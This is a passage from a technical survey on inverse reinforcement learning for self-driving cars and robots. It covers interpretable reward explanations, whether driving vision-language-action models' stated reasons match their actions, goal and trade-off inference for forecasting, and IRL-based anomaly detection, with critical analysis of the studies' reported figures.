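The researchers tested this on a simulated agent that rescues people from a burning building. They trained the agent on a known reward, recovered a reward from 1,000 of its trajectories, and generated pairs of paths to explain the recovered reward. A small neural network stood in for the human reader. After training on 800 pairs, it predicted the recovered reward of new paths with a correlation of at most 0.60. How much the network learned depended most on the size of the difference in reward and little on brevity.

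A correlation of 0.60 accounts for only about a third of the variation. Wehner and colleagues tested one reward function in one environment, and they did not test human readers, who might benefit more from short examples than a network does. They also measured how well the pairs explain the recovered reward, which doesn't show whether that reward explains the agent. Even if the function gives swerving a low score, someone still has to run the machine to find out whether it would swerve.

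### A car that uses its recovered reward

A recovered reward function can differ from the mechanism that produces a machine's behaviour, but it becomes part of that mechanism if developers build it into the machine. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, studied an experimental planner from Motional, a self-driving car company. The planner, trained by IRL on 80 hours of human driving, generates 146 candidate paths, gives each a reward for how human-like it is, and takes the path with the highest reward. Nobody knows the human drivers' true rewards, but anyone with the software can examine the network that serves as the car's reward function.

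To make that network readable, the researchers replaced its last layer. The new version first scores each path on concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", then calculates the reward from those scores alone. They trained it to choose the same paths as the original planner and to recognise the concepts from labelled examples. In simulation, the change altered the driving by less than 1%.

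The concept scores were much less reliable than the driving. On average, only 23% of the network's concept detections matched the labels. The planner still ranked paths with 94% to 95% accuracy, so the scores probably contain useful information that their names do not describe. An explanation based on these scores can therefore refer to a real step in the calculation by a misleading name.

The team drove the car on closed courses with a safety driver and describes three incidents:

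| What happened | The driver's first explanation | What the concepts suggested | What the follow-up showed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car kept stopping before a pick-up area | The pick-up area | Parked cars nearby | It moved off once the driver had taken it away from the parked cars |
| The car kept stopping beside a traffic cone | The cone | A stopped vehicle, though there was none | It stopped in the same place without the cone |
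| The car stopped safely for a cyclist | No concern at first | The planner had not recognised the cyclist | Separate safety rules had stopped the car |

The cone test is a proper counterfactual and rules out the cone as the cause, but it does not prove that an imaginary vehicle was responsible. In the pick-up area, the team used a version of the software in which the concepts ran alongside the original planner without affecting its choices, so the explanation there was not designed to describe how the planner made those choices.

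The cyclist case matters most for anyone working from logs. The planner lacked suitable inputs for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit this one, yet the car reliably stopped. An analyst would see the car stop and wrongly infer a reward for avoiding cyclists. The driver, who could see the concept scores, became more cautious and started the later tests at lower speeds.

The researchers then showed videos of the incidents to 120 US residents recruited online. Half saw the concept explanation, and the other half were told only that the car had learned from expert human drivers. Participants rated their agreement with the driver's mistaken first explanation on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 3.37 with the concept explanation and 5.46 without it, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations, which is very large for a study of this kind. By incident, the difference was 0.83 standard deviations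 for the pick-up area, 1.04 for the cone and 1.39 for the cyclist.

These ratings show that people abandoned a wrong explanation, but not that they could predict the car's behaviour better. The researchers also left a fourth incident out of their results. In that incident, the concept explanation attributed sudden braking to a stopped vehicle, but later analysis traced it to a fault in the path-generation software. The explanation also had a statistically significant effect on people's ratings. People seem able to find a concept explanation persuasive whether or not it identifies the cause.

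### Reasons that machines write about themselves

Many recent driving systems are **vision-language-action models**, neural networks that take in camera images and output both a path and text describing the vehicle's actions. For example, the text might describe the car as slowing down for a pedestrian. If that description is accurate, nobody needs to infer a reward function to explain the braking.

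But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with the path it produces. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey, notes that some models produce both from the same visual features, without the path depending on the reasons. Researchers can check whether the reasons match the actions, and they can change the reasons to see whether the actions change.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, did both with recordings of real roads. They edited each model's reasons while leaving the images alone, for example by replacing "nudge left" with "nudge right". They subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase, then compared what remained with the effect of blanking the cameras. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *VLADriveBench*, ran similar tests in a driving simulator. Their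 results for three models were:

| Model | Do the reasons match the actions? | Does changing their meaning change the actions? |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Mostly: it went the way it said in 187 of 202 scenes | Slightly: at most about 10% of the effect of blanking the cameras |
| ORION | Mostly: 74% to 100% agreement about speed | Hardly at all |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | Often not: it went the way it said in 71 of 155 scenes | Yes: 14% to 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and strongly in the simulator |

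The models whose reasons best matched their behaviour were also the ones whose reasons affected it least. With ORION, a passage that made the car plan a shorter path worked just as well after the researchers shuffled its words. Repeating the word "depicts" had almost twice the effect, so the text was influencing the path through something other than its meaning.

Alpamayo-1.5's 71 out of 155 is no better than chance. Some of the mismatches may come from the measure, which uses only the side where the path ends, so a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend still counts as going right. In the simulator, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues found another benign cause. The model kept writing that it was slowing down when the car had already almost stopped.

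Studies also disagree about how much Alpamayo-1.5's reasons affect its path. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave it reasons for several conflicting manoeuvres and its path did not change, but they tried this on only one scene. In the simulator, telling it about a car that was not there made it travel 20 metres less in six seconds. Its developers had trained it on real roads, and Nguyen, Guo and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar simulated images made it rely more on the text. The text's influence probably depends on how well the model can interpret the images.

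A model whose reasons affect its actions is easier to explain, but a false reason can make the car crash. When the researchers repeatedly inserted the claim that the road was clear, the car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped for a car blocking the lane.

Developers can train a model to make its reasons and actions agree. For robot arms, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a method that simulates several possible actions and picks one whose outcome fits the robot's written plan. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) reward a driving model when its reasons match its actions, fit the scene and follow from one another. Their model responded 1.6 times as strongly as a leading one to rare situations that they created by editing images. They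 acknowledge that agreement is necessary but not sufficient, since a model could write consistent reasons and still choose its path some other way.

*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes the reasons from a rule-based planner's record of its constraints, safety checks and scores, then trains a network on those reasons and the resulting paths. The reasons accurately describe the planner, but the same editing tests would be needed to find out whether they also describe the network.

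A recovered reward matches the actions because the analyst fitted it to them. As with AutoVLA's reasons, the match does not show that anything like the reward caused them. Unlike a recovered reward, written reasons can mention something the analyst never thought to measure, such as a speed bump or a toll gate. The analyst could add that feature to the reward and see whether the fit improves on new driving. The next step would be to erase the speed bump from the camera images, as Manalu and colleagues did with other objects, and check whether the car still slows down.

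## Predicting what a robot or vehicle will do next

A recovered reward function can predict a machine's choices even if it misdescribes how the machine makes them. But the function's weights are not enough on their own. To predict what a car will do at a junction, an observer also has to infer where the car is going.

A destination, such as a motorway exit, may matter for only a few seconds, and an observer can check it by waiting to see where the car goes. The reward weights on speed, comfort and risk should carry over from one junction to the next, but nobody can observe them directly. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* describes a model that separates the two, with one layer for discrete decisions such as yielding or merging and another for speed and smoothness within each decision.

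### Inferring a destination

In **inverse planning**, the observer works out how sensible the path so far would be for each place the car might be going. Albrecht, Brewitt and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Goal-based Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Driving*, combine this with Bayes' rule in a driving system called IGP2:

P(destination | path) ∝ P(destination) · exp(r̄ − r̂)

Here r̂ is the reward of the best route to the destination from where the observer first saw the car, and r̄ is the reward of the best route that begins with the path the car took. The difference is the reward the car has already given up if it is heading there. The exponential works as it does in maximum-entropy IRL, and the observer rescales the scores so that they add up to one. IGP2's reward function combines driving time, jerk, the curvature of the path and the distance to the car in front, and the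 researchers defined it by hand instead of recovering it from a log.

Suppose 70% of cars go straight on at a junction and 30% turn right, and one car slows down as it approaches. If it is going straight on, slowing has cost it 2 units of reward. If it is turning, it had to slow anyway, and doing so slightly early has cost it only 0.2:

| Destination | Before | r̂ | r̄ | exp(r̄ − r̂) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
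| Straight on | 0.70 | −10 | −12 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Right turn | 0.30 | −14 | −14.2 | 0.82 | 0.72 |

If this driver gives lost time only half as much weight, both losses halve and the probability of a turn falls to 51%. An observer who assumes the wrong weights can therefore mistake an unhurried driver for one who is about to turn.

Albrecht and colleagues tested IGP2 on simulated cars whose destinations they had set. In one scenario, IGP2 inferred that a car slowing at a junction was waiting to turn, so the car IGP2 controlled could pull out sooner. It finished in 7.2 seconds on average, compared with 9.8 for a planner that predicted other cars would keep their lane and speed, and 12.9 for one that always gave way. IGP2 was about two seconds faster than the constant-speed planner in two other scenarios and almost no faster in a fourth.

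A version of IGP2 that planned for only the most probable destination was slightly faster in some scenarios. But when the researchers made the other car slow down and then unexpectedly accelerate straight on, this version had a collision in 2% to 3% of runs. The full version, which also planned for less likely destinations, had no collisions.

The simulated cars used the same set of manoeuvres that IGP2 searched through, which made their behaviour easier to recognise than that of real drivers. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues (2021), in *GRIT*, tested several methods on recordings of people driving through three junctions and a roundabout. The drivers' rewards were unknown, but the recordings showed where each driver went. IGP2's inverse planning was less accurate than a neural network trained to predict destinations directly, and it was too slow to run in real time. In 1% to 10% of samples,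 depending on the location, its search found no route to the driver's true destination and gave that destination a probability of zero.

The researchers' own method, GRIT, uses small decision trees based on features such as speed and whether the car is in the correct lane for an exit. It matched the neural network at two of the four locations and was slightly less accurate at the others. Its advantage is that a program can prove facts about the trees, for example that being in the correct lane always gives an exit at least a certain probability. Neither GRIT nor the neural network uses a reward function, so an observer apparently doesn't need one for ordinary traffic at a familiar junction.

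### Inferring the trade-offs

Even when the observer knows the destination, the route still depends on the weights. In *Predicting Human Reaching Motion in Collaborative Tasks Using Inverse Optimal Control*, Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson recorded two people standing side by side and placing coloured balls on pegs. They recovered a cost function for one person's reaching movements from smoothness features and 16 distances between the two bodies. The person's true cost was unknown. They gave the predictor the starting and final posture of each movement, so it only had to predict the path between them.

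The recovered cost had an average error score of 31.0 on movements left out of the fit. A hand-tuned cost that ignored the other person scored 34.1, and one that gave the same weight to speed and all 16 distances scored 65.0. The improvement over the better hand-tuned cost is only 9%, and it was measured on seven movements by one pair of people. Updating the prediction as the partner moved reduced the error from 52.9 to 44.9 on an eighth movement, in which the partner got in the way, but made the predictions slightly worse on the original seven.

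Drivers also have to respond to one another. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues, in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, predicted 92 merges by human drivers on US Highway 101. They used IRL to learn reward functions from the recordings, then estimated each driver's social value orientation, the angle that *SocialTraj* also uses. A driver with angle φ maximises cos φ times their own reward plus sin φ times the other driver's. An angle of zero is selfish, and 45 degrees gives both drivers equal weight. The drivers' true rewards were unknown, so the researchers compared predicted and actual positions:

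| Model of the drivers | Squared position error, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Each plans alone and expects others to stay in lane (baseline) | 1.00 |
| They respond to one another, but all are selfish | 0.95 |
| Each has the best fixed angle for that merge | 0.82 |
| Each has an angle that the model updates during the merge | 0.75 |

The paper reports this as a 25% reduction in prediction error. Because the errors are squared, the typical error in metres fell by only about 13%. The baseline was also a planner, so the result does not show that reward-based prediction beats a learned forecaster.

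The updated angles may not reflect a stable preference either. In one merge, a driver appeared selfish, then cooperative while dropping back to open a gap, then selfish again once the other car was in. That looks more like a brief decision to let someone in, which is closer to a goal, such as a destination, than to a weight in a reward function.

### Why a reward might predict better in new conditions

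The main reason to predict from a reward function is that it can predict behavior in conditions the log does not cover. In the one-step example, when the machine recomputed its action after its motor weakened, the action matched the prediction from the recovered cost, not the prediction from a policy copied from the log. A wet road similarly changes the physics for a car.

An automated car approaching a red light at 15 m/s (54 km/h) needs a distance of at least v²/(2μg) to stop, where v is its speed, μ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road, and g the acceleration due to gravity. On a dry road with μ = 0.7, this distance is about 16 metres. If rain halves μ to 0.35, the distance doubles to about 33 metres.

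Suppose the log covers only dry roads, and the car always starts braking 25 metres before the line. A copied policy would still start braking at 25 metres in the rain. Even with the brakes at their limit, the car would cross the line at about 7 m/s. A planner using the recovered reward, with a large penalty for crossing on red, would start braking at least 33 metres away.

This prediction is correct only if three premises hold. One is that the recovered reward function is also accurate in conditions the log doesn't cover. On dry roads the car had nine metres to spare, so it never had to choose between braking harshly and crossing the line. A reward function with only a small penalty for crossing could fit the same log, and under that function the car might roll over the line in the rain.

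The analyst also has to know how the physics has changed. Someone who believed rain had reduced the friction coefficient only to 0.5 would calculate a stopping distance of 23 metres and see no reason for the car to brake earlier than usual.

Finally, the car has to detect the wet road. If its planner still assumes a friction of 0.7, it will start braking at 25 metres, just as the copied policy predicts. The analyst therefore needs the car's own friction estimate to predict its commands, and the true friction to predict how the car will move in response. If the car runs a trained network that does not replan, a log of its driving in the rain would be more useful than a reward function recovered from dry roads.

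### Reward-based and black-box predictors

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in a driving simulation. A robot car has to get past two trucks that block the middle and right lanes. Its best move is to pull into the left lane ahead of another car, whose driver will slow down to make room. This driver, which the paper calls a human, is a program that maximises a reward the researchers wrote, so they knew the true reward.

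One predictor recovers the driver's weights on a list of features, including closeness to other cars. The other, a **black-box** predictor, is a neural network that learns to predict the driver's actions directly, without assuming any objective. The researchers first trained both on data from the driver alone on the road. The reward-based predictor already predicted that the driver would make room, because it modeled the driver as wanting to avoid other cars. The network's training data contained no reactions to other cars, so it predicted none, and the robot waited and merged behind the driver.

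Adding recordings of the driver near a car moving at constant speed did not improve the network. Recordings of the robot's own attempts did not help either, because the robot never tried to merge in front and so never triggered the response the network needed to learn. The network matched the reward-based predictor only when the researchers gave it examples of the best possible merges, and it needed about ten times as much data.

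In this first test, the reward-based predictor had the right features and the right model of how the driver planned. The researchers then changed the driver, for example by adding a blind spot, making it plan only one step ahead, or making it try to stay in front of the robot. The robot still generally did at least as well with the reward-based predictor. Predictors trained on the original driver and tested on the changed ones gave a similar result.

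However, the researchers scored the robot's success at its task, which a wrong prediction can improve. The reward-based predictor incorrectly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down. This made the robot more likely to merge in front, which happened to work well because the robot's own planner didn't plan far enough ahead. Swamy and colleagues expect black-box predictors to perform better in general once they have enough of the right data.

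Hu, Sun and Tomizuka (2019), in *Generic Prediction Architecture Considering both Rational and Irrational Driving Behaviors*, found a similar weakness in a network trained on roundabout driving by humans, whose true rewards were unknown. Its forecasts one second ahead were off by 0.5 to 0.7 metres on average. The researchers then created four situations by varying the speed of a car entering the roundabout. The network forecast no collisions at two of the speeds. At another, every forecast ended in a collision, and at the fourth, more than half did, although either driver could have avoided a crash by braking.

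When researchers added trajectories from a planner that used a recovered cost function, the share of forecasts with a collision fell from 70% to 30% in one situation. The drop makes the forecasts more plausible, but nobody drove the invented situations, so there is no true outcome to compare the forecasts with. The 30% also depends on how many planned trajectories the researchers added, and with enough of them the share fell almost to zero.

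### How current forecasters compare

Most current forecasters are neural networks that learn directly from recorded traffic. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (Wang, Lavoie and colleagues, 2025) describes rapid progress on standard benchmarks but often large drops in accuracy in unfamiliar settings. The benchmarks also give forecasters little data about each driver. In the Waymo Open Motion dataset, for example, a forecaster gets one second of past movement and has to predict up to eight seconds ahead (*RetroMotion*, 2025), and one second is rarely long enough to tell a cautious driver from a hurried one.

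Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can still be useful as part of such a network. In *Foresight in Motion*, Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025) divide the road scene into a grid and use maximum-entropy IRL to give each cell a reward for the target vehicle. Their system samples routes that follow these rewards, then turns the routes into a few forecasts. They tested it on recorded traffic, where the true rewards were unknown.

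On the nuScenes benchmark, the closest of the system's five forecasts was off by 0.88 metres on average, compared with 0.96 for the next best method. On Argoverse 1, the closest of six forecasts ended 1.20 metres from the true endpoint, slightly worse than the 1.17 metres of HiVT, a network that predicts trajectories directly. But the system was better than the other single models at estimating how likely its best forecast was.

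Removing the reward-based part more than doubled the average error at the endpoint, from 1.01 to 2.19 metres. This mainly shows how heavily this design relies on its reward module, rather than that rewards improve prediction in general, because the stripped-down system was also much worse than ordinary networks such as HiVT, though the two were tested on different parts of the dataset. The recovered reward is also a new map for each scene, so it is closer to a guess about the vehicle's route than to a set of lasting preferences. An analyst could not use it to work out how the same car would trade comfort against stopping distance in the rain.

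### Helping people anticipate a robot car

Passengers also have to predict what an autonomous car will do. If a car's reward function weights safety far more than speed, the car may brake suddenly when someone merges ahead, which can frighten a passenger who doesn't know its priorities. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (2017) proposes showing people examples of the car's behaviour, chosen to reveal its objective as clearly as possible. The developers already know the reward function in this case, and the passenger has to infer it from the examples.

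A clip of the car changing lanes on an empty road would be a poor choice for showing how it drives, because an aggressive car and a defensive one would do it the same way. A clip of the car speeding up to cut in front of someone is much more informative. But the best clips for a computer may not be best for people, who often cannot tell a perfect trajectory from a slightly worse one.

People can also draw different conclusions from the same clip. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) describes one viewer who sees the car merge and decides it is aggressive, and another who decides it just likes changing lanes. A second clip, of the car staying in its lane on an empty road, would help rule out the latter explanation.

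### When several rewards fit

An analyst faces the same problem as these viewers when several reward functions fit a log. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, compare three ways to choose a policy for the new conditions:

- pick any reward function that fits and use its best policy
- pick the policy with the smallest possible loss in the worst case
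- pick the policy with the smallest average loss across the functions that fit

Lazzati and Metelli argue that picking an arbitrary reward function is too optimistic, and that planning for the worst case can be too cautious and hard to compute. Planning for the average is easier than it looks, because a policy's total reward is a sum of individual rewards. The policy that does best on average across many reward functions is therefore also the best policy for their average, the **reward centroid**. They derive a formula for this centroid and an algorithm that estimates it from recorded behaviour.

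The average exists only if the analyst limits how large the rewards can be, and the choice of limits affects the result. A common choice is to treat all rewards between −1 and 1 as equally likely, but Lazzati and Metelli show that this makes some policies more likely than others before the analyst has seen any data. They choose limits that avoid this bias.

The centroid is a sensible guide for a robot that has to act without knowing exactly what its teacher wanted, which is the paper's purpose. It can be misleading as a forecast. Suppose two reward functions fit a car's log equally well, and the car comes up behind a parked van:

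| Action | Reward function A | Reward function B | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Pass on the right | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Stop behind the van | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A car with reward function A passes on the left and one with reward function B passes on the right, but an analyst who uses the centroid would predict that the car will stop. The analyst would forecast better by computing the best action under each function and reporting both possibilities.

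### Widening the forecast when the model fails

Sometimes none of the candidate reward functions is right. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) describe a way to make the forecast less certain when this happens. They assume a Boltzmann-rational person, who takes each action with a probability proportional to exp(β·Q), where Q is the action's long-run reward. They use β to measure how far to trust the model, rather than how consistent the person is, and update it after every action.

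Suppose a model predicts that a person will walk straight to a door. Stepping straight ahead has a Q of 0, and stepping to either side has a Q of −0.5. With a β of 10, the probability of a straight step is 99%. With a β of 0.05, all three steps are about equally likely. If the robot starts by giving the two values of β equal probability, it predicts a straight step with 66% probability. When the person steps to the left, the probability of the high β falls from 50% to 2%. The probability that the next step will be straight drops to 35%, and the robot leaves more room on both sides.

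The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter that had to fly past. The people's true rewards were unknown, but the researchers had set their destinations. When people walked straight to a destination the quadcopter knew about, updating β made little difference. When they walked around a coffee spill missing from its model, the version that updated β almost always kept a safe distance. Versions with β fixed at 10 or 0.05 came closer to the person and took longer to reach their own destination. When the quadcopter didn't know where people were going, all three versions kept similar distances, but the one that updated β was several seconds faster.

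A low β widens the forecast without correcting it. The quadcopter's model still leaves out the spill, so the forecast includes steps in every direction, even into the coffee. Designers also have to decide how wide the forecast may become. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) limits the width with a minimum β, which designers set according to the range of human actions they want to guard against.

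The same method could be applied to an automated car, where a fall in β might also serve as an alarm. But β falls only after the car has done something unexpected. In the wet-road example, an analyst might expect the car to start braking 33 metres from the line. If it is still travelling at 15 m/s 30 metres away, the forecast will widen to include running the red light, but by then the car can no longer stop in time.

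## Detecting departures from usual behaviour

In the wet-road example, the first sign of trouble was that the car did not brake where the model predicted it would. An analyst can look for such departures systematically by learning a reward function from trajectories recorded in normal operation, scoring new trajectories with it, and raising an alarm when a score is unusually low.

In the earlier braking example, the fitted weights gave gentle braking a reward of −3.00 and late braking −5.35. Suppose the driver's rewards usually average −3.2, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Late braking is then about three standard deviations below average, so it would trigger an alarm set at two.

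A low score can also come from a bad situation. A driver at the back of a long queue loses reward through delay whatever they do, so this score may flag someone who is driving well. The analyst can instead compare the reward with the best achievable from the same starting point, but that requires solving the forward problem for every new trajectory.

### A detector with a measure of confidence

In *Sequential Anomaly Detection using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh and Iyengar (2019) described what they believed was the first use of IRL for this purpose. They argued that the most serious anomalies are often deliberate, and that a reward function is a natural way to describe what someone is normally trying to do.

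Their reward function is a neural network with ten outputs. The outputs share most of the network, but each learns from its own random resample of the data, so each gives a slightly different estimate of the reward. The average of the ten goes into a normality score:

n = (average estimate − usual reward) / usual standard deviation

The spread of the ten estimates shows how confident the model is. The full version of the system raises an alarm only when the normality score is −2 or lower and the spread is at most 1.5.

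Both datasets recorded people, whose true rewards were unknown. Oh and Iyengar chose ten people from a set of GPS logs of daily life and learned a reward function for each. The anomalies were mostly other people's journeys inserted into the log, plus some odd detours that Oh and Iyengar labelled by hand. They also learned a single reward function for all 442 drivers in a set of taxi trips in Porto. The anomalies in that set were trips of more than 50 minutes, cut short so that length alone would not identify them.

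In the results below, recall is the share of anomalies that raised an alarm, precision is the share of alarms that were correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. The comparison method is an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct normal data. It flags data as anomalous when it reconstructs them poorly.

| Test | Recall | Precision | F1 | F1 of the autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
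| Individuals, 10% of journeys anomalous | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Individuals, 5% anomalous | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Taxis | 0.53 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The reward-based detector was clearly better on individuals and about equal on taxis, although a version without the confidence test reached 0.70 there. Halving the share of anomalies halved the precision, because the detector raised about as many false alarms but had half as many anomalies to find.

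The confidence test raised precision a little in all three cases, but it seems a doubtful choice for a safety monitor. The ten estimates will tend to disagree most in situations unlike the training data, so the test suppresses alarms where a machine may be most likely to go wrong. Oh and Iyengar suggest passing uncertain cases to a person, which would avoid this problem but would take more work.

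### TRAP

The most detailed study of simulated vehicles is *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola, Pesé and colleagues, 2025). Its method, TRAP, learns from cars that a program drives in the MetaDrive simulator. Each car senses its surroundings with 240 simulated laser beams and 24 detectors for lane lines and road edges.

TRAP first learns a reward by ranking. The researchers add different amounts of noise to the program's driving and assume that noisier driving is worse. They then train a network so that the less noisy of two runs, A and B, tends to get the higher total reward R:

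P(B is better than A) = exp(R_B) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

As in the braking example, a total one unit higher gives a probability of 73%. Training pushes this probability towards 100% when B has less noise. The researchers wanted to avoid treating the program's driving as close to optimal, as maximum-entropy IRL would have done.

Next, the researchers mark every run that ends in a crash or off the road. The simulator supplies these labels automatically, so nobody has to decide in advance what counts as odd driving. A classifier trained on whole runs could learn to recognise the crash itself, so they cut a random amount off the end of each run. They also make many shorter copies of the crash runs, with the same labels. The classifier therefore has to find early signs of trouble in driving that has not yet gone wrong. The classifier is a small language model, DistilBERT, adapted to read a sequence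 of observations, actions and learned rewards instead of words.

The researchers trained TRAP on 5,000 runs and tested it on more than 14,000 new ones, with the final steps removed:

| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Isolation forest | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| LSTM trained on the crash labels | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Re-implementation of Oh and Iyengar's method | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

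Isolation forest is a standard anomaly detector. It flags points that a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. An LSTM is an older type of neural network for processing sequences.

It is unclear how much the learned reward contributed to TRAP's lead, because the researchers never ran TRAP without it. The nearest comparison is the LSTM, which learned from crash labels without a reward, but it is also a different kind of network. The reward's contribution may have been small. TRAP computes it only from observations that the classifier also sees, so it adds no new information and at best makes a useful pattern easier to find.

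There is also little reason to think the reward describes a goal, because it measures how closely a run resembles the program's driving without added noise. If the program had been aiming at the wrong thing, its runs with the least noise would still have ranked highest.

### How many alarms would be right

Nearly half of the test runs must have been anomalous, as the reported figures imply. Let p be the share of anomalous runs. TRAP missed 9.8% of them, or 0.098p of all runs. A precision of 0.754 means 0.326 false alarms for every correct one, which comes to 0.294p. Since the accuracy was 0.828, these two kinds of error must add up to 0.172 of all runs:

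0.098p + 0.294p = 0.172, so p ≈ 0.44

False alarms then make up about 13% of all runs. Since 56% of runs are normal, TRAP raised an alarm on about 23% of normal runs.

Another result in the study supports the figure of 44%. With some kinds of simulated sensor noise, one of the standard detectors had an F1 of 0.611 and a correlation of zero between its alarms and the labels. A detector that flags every run gets these scores if 44% of the runs are anomalous.

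The result for Oh and Iyengar's method also looks odd. By the same arithmetic, the re-implementation flagged about 97% of normal runs but only 58% of anomalous ones, which is much worse than chance. Reversing all its classifications would have given 73% accuracy. The researchers say they searched for the threshold with the best F1, yet a threshold that flagged everything would have scored 0.611 instead of 0.411. Something probably went wrong in the re-implementation or the search, so the comparison is poor evidence against the original method.

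On real roads, anomalies should be much rarer. Suppose that one run in 1,000 is anomalous and the detectors' error rates stay the same. In 100,000 runs, 100 of them anomalous, the results would be roughly:

| Detector | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 90 | 23,000 | 0.4% |
| Isolation forest | 54 | 2,300 | 2.3% |
| LSTM | 51 | 3,200 | 1.6% |

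TRAP had the best F1 in the test, but its alarms would be the least reliable here. For half of them to be correct at the same recall, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.09%, roughly 250 times lower than in the test. Its operators could raise the alarm threshold, but they would then catch fewer anomalies, and the study does not report how many fewer. A safety driver in the car could not tolerate 23,000 false alarms, though a developer who can replay each flagged run in a simulator might.

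### Rules and ordinary detectors

The labels in the TRAP test came from hand-written rules. A run counted as anomalous if the car zigzagged, braked or turned suddenly, kept crossing lane lines, or followed too closely. The rules used the car's motion, which any control log would include but TRAP's laser data did not include directly. An analyst with such a log could apply the same rules and get a perfect score, so the test cannot show that a learned detector is better than a rule monitor.

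Some of the rules also seem strict. The limit for a sudden turn was a sideways acceleration of 0.8 m/s², the level at which a fifth of people in a comfort study reported discomfort. At 50 km/h, a car exceeds this on any bend with a radius under about 240 metres. But the published formula leaves out the time between frames, so the limit the researchers actually applied is unclear.

The usual objection to rule-based detection is that somebody has to think of the rules first. *Recognition of Outlying Driving Behaviors* argues for learning to recognise dangerous driving from data, partly because developers can then adapt a detector to another country without rewriting its traffic rules. Bastola and colleagues tested whether TRAP could detect kinds of anomaly missing from its training data by leaving out two or three of the five kinds. Its F1 ranged from 0.73 to 0.87, which was better than isolation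 forest in three of four cases, but by at most 0.04.

Rules can detect unexpected decisions better than a general-purpose anomaly detector when engineers know what a sound decision looks like. *Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2020) presents a program that fits logical rules to a planner's recorded beliefs and actions, then flags the decisions that break them. It was used to find planning errors, which can arise when an engineer sets one parameter too low and the planner stops searching before finding the best action. On two simulated problems, the rules achieved higher F1 and accuracy than isolation forest, a general-purpose detector.

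Some later work keeps the idea of goal-directed behaviour but drops the reward function. In *OIL-AD*, Wang, Erfani and colleagues (2024) argue that IRL detectors usually need a dynamics model, a small set of discrete states, or a chance to experiment in the machine's environment. They train a network to copy normal behaviour and treat the score it gives each action as a measure of that action's long-run value. Their detector then checks whether the agent takes the high-scoring actions and whether the value of its situation rises steadily, as it should when an agent approaches a goal.

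They tested it on two kinds of anomaly: detours, which represent a different intention, and random disturbances. The F1 score was 0.80 for both kinds on taxis in Chengdu, China. On cargo ships and tankers off Australia, it fell to 0.40 for detours and 0.46 for disturbances, and only about 30% of alarms were correct. Normal behaviour is much harder to define for ships because they can head almost anywhere.

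The best results, 0.998 and 0.980, came from a program landing a simulated spacecraft. This was the only test on a machine's own decisions, and the program had a single written reward. The researchers used landings by less capable programs in place of detours. Those landings averaged a reward of 57, compared with 281 for the normal program, so the detector may have been responding to poor skill at the same goal.

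### Recordings of real driving

*Anomaly Detection Against GPS Spoofing Attacks on Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to a test on real vehicles. In a spoofing attack, someone broadcasts false GPS signals so that a car misjudges its position. The researchers used real recordings from South Korea and simulated the attacks. They say the recordings came from an automated vehicle, though a person was probably driving.

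They used maximum-entropy IRL to learn weights on seven features, such as acceleration and distance to the car in front, from 51 normal trajectories. Every two seconds, their system plans the best path under those weights and compares it with the path that the car's positioning software reports. A decision tree then looks at three numbers:

- the cost of the reported path divided by the cost of the best path
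- how sharply the reported path's cost has risen above its own average
- the distance between the two paths

The first two measures come directly from the recovered cost function, and on their own they did not separate normal trajectories from attacked ones. The groups separated only when the researchers added the distance. The recovered cost was therefore useful mainly for predicting where the car should be, and another good predictor might have worked just as well.

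The system detected 26 of 27 attacks, on average 16 seconds before the false position would have put the car off the road. It also raised two false alarms on 23 normal trajectories, but with so few trajectories, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%. The researchers trace one false alarm to an inaccurate road direction on their map, so the car had done nothing unusual.

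A larger test used people driving round an American roundabout. The system caught all 243 simulated attacks and raised two false alarms on 252 normal trajectories, or 0.8%. In one false alarm, the driver averaged 3.5 m/s, which is very rare there but legal. The decision tree needs examples of attacks to learn from, so the researchers claim only that it detects known kinds of attack.

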